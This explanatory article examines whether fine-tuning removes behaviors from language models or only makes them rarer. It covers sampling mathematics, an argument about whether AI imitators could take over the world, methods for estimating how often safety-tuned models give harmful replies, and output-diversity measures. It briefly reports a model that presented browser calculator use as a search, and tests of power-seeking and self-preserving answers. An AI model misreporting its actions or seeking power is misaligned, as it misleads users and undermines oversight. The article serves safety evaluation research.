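# Narrowed outputs versus removed behaviors in fine-tuned language models

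## Language models, demonstrators and the ceiling argument

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. Developers build the models behind chatbots in two broad phases. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict an enormous amount of text written by a very large number of people. Fine-tuning turns the base model into a tuned model by training it further on a much smaller body of material that the developers picked or commissioned, so that it follows instructions and stays polite.

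When asked for the same short story sixteen times, a fine-tuned language model tends to write stories that are more alike than its base model's. Things the base model wrote occasionally, such as insults or crank theories, may stop appearing altogether. Their absence doesn't show that tuning removed the ability to produce them, or that the model can now do only what the people who produced the tuning material would do. This matters for safety because one argument for trusting imitative AI is that a good imitator will not do what the people it imitates would never do. That limit seems strict if those people are a small, carefully chosen group.

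### Probabilities over text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model's output is a distribution over its vocabulary, as Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe it: one probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

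Products like this shrink quickly as replies get longer. If each token in a 100-token reply has a 90% chance given the tokens before it, the whole reply has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Almost any particular reply is therefore improbable, so it is more useful to ask about behaviors. A behavior is a set of outputs that share some property, such as containing an insult, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outputs.

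To produce text, a sampling program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore give a different reply each time. How much the replies vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the sampling program divides every score by the temperature T, exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Below 1, the most likely tokens become more likely. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 91% and 9%. Rare tokens lose proportionally far more. With two tokens and the same temperature, a probability of one in a thousand drops to roughly one in a hundred thousand.

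Some of the sameness in a model's outputs can come from the sampling settings rather than the model itself. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 outputs per prompt from both base and tuned models at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended temperature for their base model was 1.0. They also used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw.

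### Pretraining and its many authors

Pretraining needs no human labels. The training program feeds the model a passage, checks which token came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Everyone whose writing is in the data is therefore a demonstrator, usually without knowing it.

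For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can say who those people are. But the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

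The "whole pretraining population" is shorthand for a filtered slice of the English-language web plus some synthetic text. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents, blocked known spam and adult sites, dropped pages in languages other than English, and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. A classifier then scored the pages for quality, and the best ones went into the training mix up to seven times. A further stage of 100 billion tokens followed before fine-tuning, and by the team's own breakdown more than half of it was synthetic, meaning it was generated for training rather than collected. This population is still vast and varied compared with what comes next.

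### Fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining procedure to different text. The training program still raises the probability of the token that came next, but the passages are now example answers to example requests.

The classic case of training on vetted demonstrators is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing applicants who did well on a screening test. The test measured how sensitive applicants were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they could spot harmful output. The contractors wrote answers of the kind the model was supposed to give, producing a dataset that covered about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 had already been trained on billions of documents,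 and the team turned it into an assistant by training it on these demonstrations for 16 passes.

More recent demonstrators are often language models rather than people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Programs filtered out incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests, and answers that named the wrong developer. The non-reasoning version learned from a wider set of models, which according to Karouzos and colleagues included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

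Calling a language model a "demonstrator" stretches the everyday sense of the word but fits the technical one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define both demonstrators and imitators as policies for picking actions given past interactions with the environment. A human contractor and DeepSeek R1 are both policies in that sense, and either one is a demonstrator when another model is trained to reproduce its outputs.

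### Preference training and KL divergence

After supervised fine-tuning, most developers use preference training, in which human raters choose the outputs they prefer instead of writing outputs themselves.

In Ouyang and colleagues' version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of the answers came from the supervised model. The team used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They trained it so that the difference between two answers' scores would match the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. The language model then answered about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted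 the language model toward answers with high scores.

A rater judges answers rather than demonstrating them, so she can approve of one that she could never have written. Her judgment still shapes the model, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

Left alone, the reinforcement learning would drift toward whatever pleases the reward model, including answers that exploit its errors. The team therefore charged the model for moving away from the supervised version. For each answer y, the quantity to maximize was

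r(x, y) − β · log [ P_RL(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, P_RL is the model in training, P_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the price of departing from it. (For the models they released as InstructGPT they also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to limit losses on standard benchmarks.)

If we average the logarithm in that formula over the answers of the model being trained, we get the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P minus log Q over samples from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

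Take a model with two possible replies, a courteous one and a rude one. Before tuning (Q), the rude reply comes up 10% of the time; after tuning (P), 1% of the time. With natural logarithms,

KL(P‖Q) = 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.90) + 0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.10) ≈ 0.071

If tuning had reduced the probability of the rude reply to zero, the divergence would be log(1 / 0.90), or about 0.105, which is slightly larger but still finite. If instead the original model never gave the rude reply and the tuned model gives it even once in a million times, then log Q is minus infinity for a reply that P produces, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. In general, KL(P‖Q) stays finite when tuning only removes behaviors, but becomes infinite when tuning adds one that Q never produces. Reversing the order reverses these results, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite when tuning removes a behavior and finite when tuning only adds one.

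*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually called DPO, that dispenses with the reward model and with reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the key step. For any reward r, the model that best trades reward against the KL charge has an explicit formula:

P_best(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here P_ref is the reference model, normally the supervised one, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward in terms of how much more probable an answer is under the new model than under the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for which of two answers a rater prefers cancels Z(x), because both answers share a prompt. The result is an ordinary training loss on pairs, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.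 The loss still includes the KL penalty, through P_ref. If an outsider wrote the preferred answer, that writer is close to being a demonstrator, though the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers and not on copying either.

Olmo 3's last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where programs do much of the judging by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents kept close to a purely predictive base policy by a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3's last stage runs with no KL penalty, so the description does not fit at least this model.

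### The ceiling argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the clearest statement of why imitation might limit what an AI system does. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they ask whether an advanced system trained to imitate humans would gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction.

They argue that an advanced imitator very likely would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everybody die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and "easily distinguishable" from any real person. But an advanced imitator is, by assumption, good at imitating, and training pushes it toward being indistinguishable from humans, which is a safe target.

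In one of their illustrations, someone gives the imitator the opening of a story in which a superintelligence is about to conquer the world. The imitator continues it as a human author would. A human author can narrate the conquest of a fictional world, but humans are unable to produce a plan that would work in the real one, so a faithful imitation will not contain such a plan either. The ceiling here depends partly on what people are willing to do and partly on what they are able to do.

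Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper on six counterarguments, most of which describe a goal-seeking subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its output. They find each one implausible. They limit their claim to systems trained to be human-like, and they regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible, as a real danger. How strong a bound the argument establishes, even for pure imitators, is a separate question.

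### A lower ceiling for tuned models

The argument starts from the premise that no human has ever taken over the world, which holds no matter who wrote the training text. But some people do commit smaller harms, such as writing malware, running frauds and threatening strangers. Some of their writing is on the web, so an excellent imitator of the people who write there would sometimes do the same. Whether the ceiling rules out fraud as well as conquest therefore depends heavily on whose writing the model was trained on.

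Fine-tuning seems to offer a better class of demonstrator. The forty contractors who passed OpenAI's screening test presumably wrote no ransom notes for the training set. If they, and not the web at large, now set the limit on the model, then a developer could lower the ceiling by choosing demonstrators with care. The inference that would get there has three steps:

1. Tuning a model on vetted demonstrators makes its outputs less diverse.
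2. Less diverse outputs mean that the other behaviors, those the base model had from everyone else, are gone.
3. So the vetted demonstrators, and no longer the whole pretraining population, set the limit on what the model can do.

Cohen and Hutter's argument does not depend on this inference, which extends it, because their premise already covers everybody. Someone worried about misuse would be glad if the model could no longer imitate frauds, but a novelist who liked the base model's strangeness would regret the same change.

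The first step is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on what is measured and in which models. The step from "less diverse" to "gone" depends on what it means for a behavior to be within a model's support, the set of things the model can still produce. The conclusion applies the ceiling argument to a new and much smaller set of demonstrators, in a model that first learned from the old set.

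## What it means for a behavior to be within a model's support

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A language model's exact support is therefore every output it has any chance of producing. If fine-tuning removed a behavior in this sense, no amount of sampling could produce it. That almost never happens, because of how models turn scores into probabilities.

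The standard calculation, called the softmax, gives a token i with raw score zᵢ this probability at temperature T:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Softmax takes the exponential of each token's score, which is positive for any finite score, so even the lowest-scoring token has a probability above zero. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite reply that the generation rules permit is therefore in the support.

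Exact support does not distinguish one model from another. A base model, its tuned version, and an untrained network with random parameters all have the same exact support. Even the untrained network has a tiny chance of producing a Shakespeare sonnet. For replies up to any fixed length, the KL divergence between any two such models is finite in both directions, so it never takes the infinite values that would indicate a removed or added behavior.

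Tuning does not reduce a behavior's probability to zero, so it is correct to reply that the behavior has not disappeared. But this reply is weak, because an untrained network also gives a sonnet a nonzero probability, and nobody would say that the network can write poetry.

### Where real zeros come from

In practice, most true zeros come from the sampling program. Truncated sampling is any rule that sets the least likely tokens to probability zero before each draw. In the top-p version, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% and p = 0.95, the program keeps the first two, at 93.75% and 6.25%, and the others cannot appear. Dropping a token excludes every reply that needs it at that point, so over a few hundred tokens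 the rule excludes the overwhelming majority of possible replies. Greedy decoding excludes the most, because it always takes the most likely token and so allows only one reply to each prompt.

The zeros produced by truncation last only while it is turned on. If a company doesn't let users change its chatbot's sampling settings, truncation may keep a behavior from them. But anyone who has the model's parameters can turn truncation off.

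A developer can also mask a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Programs that need output in a strict format mask, at every step, all tokens that would break the format. Masking the token for a swear word doesn't reliably block the word, because the model can often spell it from smaller tokens.

Numerical rounding can accidentally set a token's probability to zero. In the 32-bit format that programs commonly use for the softmax, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at temperature 1 a token's probability rounds to zero if its score is more than about 104 below the highest score. A token that unlikely would never be sampled in practice. But in one common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 17 million, and a popular chatbot generates enough tokens for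 events with that probability to happen many times a day.

### Why single outputs are a poor guide

The ceiling argument is about behaviors rather than the single outputs that exact support describes. A behavior's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that exhibit it, so it can be large even when each of those outputs has negligible probability.

A model that chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible replies, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so it is very unlikely to give the same reply twice. If a tenth of those replies contain an insult, the model will insult the user about one time in ten, even though the probability of any particular insulting reply is close to zero.

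A developer who checks that a specific terrible sentence has become a billion times less likely has learned little about terrible sentences in general, because the model may have an enormous number of other ways to say the same thing. Outputs can also become far less varied without a behavior becoming rarer. If one reply in ten contains an insult, tuning could remove almost every phrasing of it and leave a single stock phrase that still appears in one reply in ten.

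### Accessible and empirical support

A useful notion of support needs a threshold above zero. Wu and colleagues supply one in their study of models that answer questions with checkable solutions. They write s(x) for the probability that one sampled response to question x is correct, under a stated decoding protocol that includes the temperature and any truncation. For a threshold ε, the accessible set is

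A(ε) = { x : s(x) > ε }

that is, all the questions that the model answers correctly more often than ε. A correct answer is only one kind of behavior, and the definition carries over to the rest. A behavior is in a model's accessible support if its probability exceeds a stated threshold, under a stated prompt and sampling method. Leave out any of those and the statement has no definite meaning. Insults can be accessible at a threshold of one in a million and inaccessible at one in a hundred, from the same model on the same afternoon.

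Researchers cannot read these probabilities off directly, so they draw samples and look. The empirical support is whatever turned up at least once in n samples. If a behavior has probability p, one sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it enters the empirical support is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of the behavior | 16 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
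|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A behavior that a model produces with probability p per sample starts to show up reliably when the number of samples passes 1/p. With far fewer samples, an observer will usually report that the behavior does not exist.

Benchmarks use the same formula under the name pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, averaged over the questions. The result can depend heavily on k. Wu and colleagues report results on a set of dice problems for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, before the reinforcement learning they were studying. With up to four attempts at each problem, the model solved none. With 32 attempts it solved 10%, with 2,048 it solved 54%, and with 8,192 it solved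 them all. Someone who stopped at four attempts would have wrongly concluded that these problems were outside the model's support.

With enough samples, almost any behavior can appear to be within a model's support. If the answers are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1000 of over 99.99%. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches 100% for every question that has an answer and every model with an untruncated softmax, so it shows only that the correct answer has nonzero probability, which is exact support. The threshold therefore has to depend on the question being studied, and could be, for example, the number of responses a model will produce before its developer replaces it.

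Chance also affects comparisons of empirical support. Suppose a behavior has a probability of exactly 1/n, and we draw two batches of n samples from the same model. About 23% of the time, the behavior appears in the first batch but not the second, which looks like a loss. An apparent gain is equally likely. Wu and colleagues count the questions that reinforcement learning gained and lost in this way, so some of the individual changes may be noise, though noise alone would not favor losses over gains.

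### Which prompts count

Whether a tuned model can still produce a behavior can depend on whether we mean in response to a particular prompt, to some ordinary prompt, or to any input at all. For example, a model asked for a birthday message may have no realistic chance of replying with a threat, but an equally innocent request might still produce one. If no ordinary request does, some bizarre string of characters might.

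In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that sampling repeatedly from the same prompt can reveal harmful replies that greedy decoding misses. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 openly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals, and had an automatic judge score the replies. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1.0, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

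With that many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests, even if the model refused every time. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes such mistakes much less often, at least when the reply is a refusal. Some of the rarest "harmful" replies could still be errors.

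Researchers have found that non-adversarial rewordings of a request can shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A behavior that is too unlikely to show up in samples under one wording may show up under another, so even thousands of samples from a single prompt are weak evidence of how the model will respond to similar prompts.

How often a behavior appears in ordinary use depends on its average probability over the prompts that people actually send. Suppose a behavior never appears on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and appears 10% of the time on the remaining one. Its average probability is then one in 10,000. A tester who draws a million samples from one of the 999 prompts will find nothing, while a tester who draws one sample from each of 100,000 different prompts should find the behavior about ten times.

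*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that standard modern transformers can, for almost every setting of their parameters, produce any output from some input. The proof allows arbitrary vectors of numbers as input, so it does not directly cover typed prompts. Even when an input that produces a given output exists, nothing guarantees that anyone can find it. An attacker may also need to have the harmful text already, as when asking a model to repeat a passage word for word.

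The ceiling argument is about what an imitator will do, so ordinary prompts bear on it most directly. Someone worried about misuse also has to consider the prompts a determined attacker could find. These outnumber ordinary prompts but are still a tiny part of all possible inputs.

### A behavior with a probability of one in a million

Suppose a tuned model threatens the user in an average of one in a million responses to ordinary prompts. Before release, a tester samples and reads 1,000 responses to ordinary prompts. The chance that any of them contains a threat is about 0.1%, so about 999 out of 1,000 testers who did this would find none.

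A clean result does limit how common the behavior can be, but only loosely. The method is to ask how large p would have to be for a clean result to be surprising. Wu and colleagues give the exact bound after zero sightings in n independent samples:

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so with n = 1,000, u is about 0.003. If the true probability were that high or higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one threat. u is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

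The tester can therefore say that threats occur in fewer than 3 responses in 1,000, a limit 3,000 times higher than the true rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million samples without a threat. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 samples per prompt when they compared base and tuned models. If a behavior is absent from all 16, that only rules out probabilities above 17% for that prompt.

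After release, even a very rare behavior can occur often. OpenAI has announced that its models reach more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. If a billion people each got one response a week, a one-in-a-million threat would occur about 1,000 times a week. This estimate is cautious, because Angell and colleagues put the use of language models at billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

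Whether the threats are effectively "gone" depends on how many messages are considered. A user who sends 50 messages a day would wait about 55 years, on average, to receive one. The company handles messages from all its users, so it sees a threat about once a week and receives complaints.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's much larger tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a fresh one. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary traffic, the share of bad replies directly estimates how often the new model will misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

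The estimates were often good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

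The method stops working for behaviors below a known frequency. Williams and colleagues preregistered a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehavior, which matches the 3/n rule for 100,000 samples. OpenAI adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the one-in-a-million threat is five times rarer than that. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

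### Forecasting what a small test missed

Counting how often a behavior appears in a model's outputs discards information about how likely it is. Two prompts may both have produced only polite refusals, even though one has a 1% chance of producing something dangerous and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) bases its forecasting method on that difference.

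The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled output shows the behavior in question. Most of the danger in a large deployment tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the maximum rises as the number of queries grows. Even if all of the first 1,000 queries are unlikely to produce the behavior, one of the next 100,000 may be likely to. The task is to predict how fast the maximum rises.

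Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supplies the shape of the curve. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. For a broad class of distributions, log S(ψ) is approximately a straight line once ψ is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that such maxima approach.

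As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the cutoff for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the cutoff for the top 0.1% is one in 10,000. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor, here 1.5. The cutoff for the top 0.01% should then be about one in 460, and for the top 0.001%, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would reach, about one in 60. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would be very unlikely to see the behavior, but the larger deployment should include a query that produces it about once in 60 replies.

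To test the method, the team had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models were to give harmful instructions. In most experiments they computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword in it, which takes a single pass through the model, rather than sampling replies. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

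The prediction fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method, and underestimates are the errors that lead a developer to release something unsafe.

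The gap was wider for forecasts of how often a deployed model will receive a query that routinely elicits the behavior. The team set a threshold, such as a 50% chance of producing the keyword, and made forecasts only where the test would be expected to contain less than one query above it. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of thousands.

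Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for empirical support, but with a different probability for each query. They found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, so an adversary who tries enough queries doesn't need a prompt that works reliably.

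One weakness of these experiments, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge, is that the probability of a specific harmful sentence is only a lower bound on the probability of harmful instructions, because the model can phrase them in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for the keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

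The method also worked for behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives to a model, and forecast how likely each model setup was to pick power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But a model's answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks.

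All of these forecasts depend on ten data points, so an unlucky test set can change the slope of the fitted line. They also depend on the test queries coming from the same source as the deployment queries, but real attackers adapt when something fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. The largest deployments the team checked were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from a few hundred queries to billions is a larger jump, and nobody has verified that the line stays straight over that range.

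Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of compute, so later work by Angell and colleagues uses importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities from fewer samples. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding to its internal activations a vector that pushes it away from refusal, and sample replies from the copy. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy produces harmful replies half the time and those replies are on average 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The team could estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples.

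The method requires the copy to give a positive probability to everything the original can produce, or equivalently, a finite KL(original‖copy). Angell and colleagues guarantee this by mixing a little of the original back into the copy. They also use extreme value theory to predict the average and worst harm on untested queries, this time without relying on hand-picked sentences.

Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals and its exact probabilities, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. RareTrap, the method Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and replies. It generates a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations on them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the prompts pass the cutoff at each of six stages, the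 final behavior has a probability of one in a million, though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten. With as few as 200 evaluations, the team estimated how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents to make their worst failures easier to forecast. During training, it randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment.

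RareTrap's probabilities are estimated over a well-defined set of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues build from the vocabulary of a second language model using a fixed mathematical recipe. Few people would ever type these prompts. Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a way to compare models under identical conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use. When they used a different second model to build the prompts, the estimated probability for the same target model could change substantially.

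## What output diversity measures, and how much tuning reduces it

The argument that a tuned model is bounded by its demonstrators starts from the claim that tuning makes the model's outputs less diverse. Most experiments support that claim, but researchers measure diversity in several ways, and tuning can lower one measure while raising another. None of these measures captures support, the set of outputs a model can give, because a diversity score depends almost entirely on the outputs the model gives often, and support can include outputs it gives once in a million tries.

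### Four measures

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's output is. If the model gives output y with probability P(y), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. A model that chooses evenly among 8 outputs has 3 bits of entropy, because 2³ = 8. Entropy ignores what the outputs contain. Two replies that differ by a comma count as different outputs, exactly as a sonnet and a tax return do.

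Mean pairwise embedding distance does take content into account. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. For K outputs with vectors e₁ to e_K, the measure is

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of outputs

The diversity score is 0 if all the output vectors point the same way and close to 1 if the outputs are unrelated.

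The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. A program puts the cosines in a K-by-K table, divides the table by K, and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K, which add up to 1. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Sixteen identical outputs have a Vendi score of 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones have a score of 16. If the sixteen fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the score is 2. If fifteen are identical and one is unrelated, it is about 1.26.

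The branching factor applies entropy to single steps. It is the exponentiated entropy rate, where the entropy rate is the entropy of the whole reply divided by its length. For replies of N tokens, with H in natural logarithms,

B = exp(H / N)

A branching factor of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

### Low diversity with a large support

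Take the model that chooses evenly among 8 outputs, and suppose it has no others. Now give it a probability of one in 10,000 of drawing instead from a set of 2¹⁰⁰ other outputs, all equally likely. Its support has grown from 8 outputs to more than 10³⁰. Its entropy is now

0.9999 × 3 + 0.0001 × 100 + 0.0015 ≈ 3.01 bits

The first term is the entropy of the usual outputs and the second is the entropy of the new ones, each weighted by how often the model draws from that set. The last term is the small uncertainty about which set the model will draw from. So the entropy barely changes, even though the model can now produce 10³⁰ outputs that it couldn't before.

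A second model chooses evenly among 1,024 outputs and gives every other output a probability of zero. Its entropy is 10 bits, more than three times the first model's, but its support is smaller by a factor of more than 10²⁷. Inferring support from entropy would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

Low diversity limits how common a distinct group of replies can be. Suppose that a fraction p of the replies to a prompt differ from all the others by an embedding distance of at least 0.5. Two randomly chosen replies come from different groups with probability 2p(1 − p), so the mean distance is at least half of that, or p(1 − p). If the mean distance is 0.05, the smaller group can make up at most about 5% of replies, but the mean distance doesn't reveal whether its share is one in a hundred, one in a million or zero.

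### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of where tuning reduces diversity, comparing 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three are versions of Think, the reasoning model, and three are versions of Instruct, which answers directly. Each set of three has one version from after supervised fine-tuning, one from after DPO, and one from after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

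The team gave each model 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. They sampled 16 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed Think's written-out reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only final answers.

On average, the mean embedding distance between replies to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The figures below show the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

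| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, where two other models had written most of its training answers. Instruct learned from a wider set of models and lost much more of its diversity in DPO. Think had kept less diversity than Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, but by the end of training Instruct had kept slightly less. The study's abstract describes Think as collapsing more in aggregate, which is true only of the earlier stage.

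Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the training data, which is plausible. In some places they say only that the losses "co-vary" with the data, but in others they say the data determine the losses, which this comparison can't establish. Besides having a different number of teachers, Instruct's training set dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software tools. Instruct's supervised stage also started from Think's supervised model instead of the base model, so its 38% is the loss that remained after a second round of training. Nobody has yet trained two Olmo models that differ only in how many teachers they had.

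The averages hide large differences between tasks. Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only 20% on XSum, which asks for very short summaries of news stories. On PRISM, which contains conversations about values and controversial subjects, both Think and Instruct kept 22%. PRISM may be the most interesting of the 15 tasks for a safety argument, because a narrower range of replies there could mean that some opinions have become rare. The study cannot show whether this happened, or to which opinions. Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model could keep a high diversity score while losing viewpoints, or seem to have collapsed while still expressing the ones that matter.

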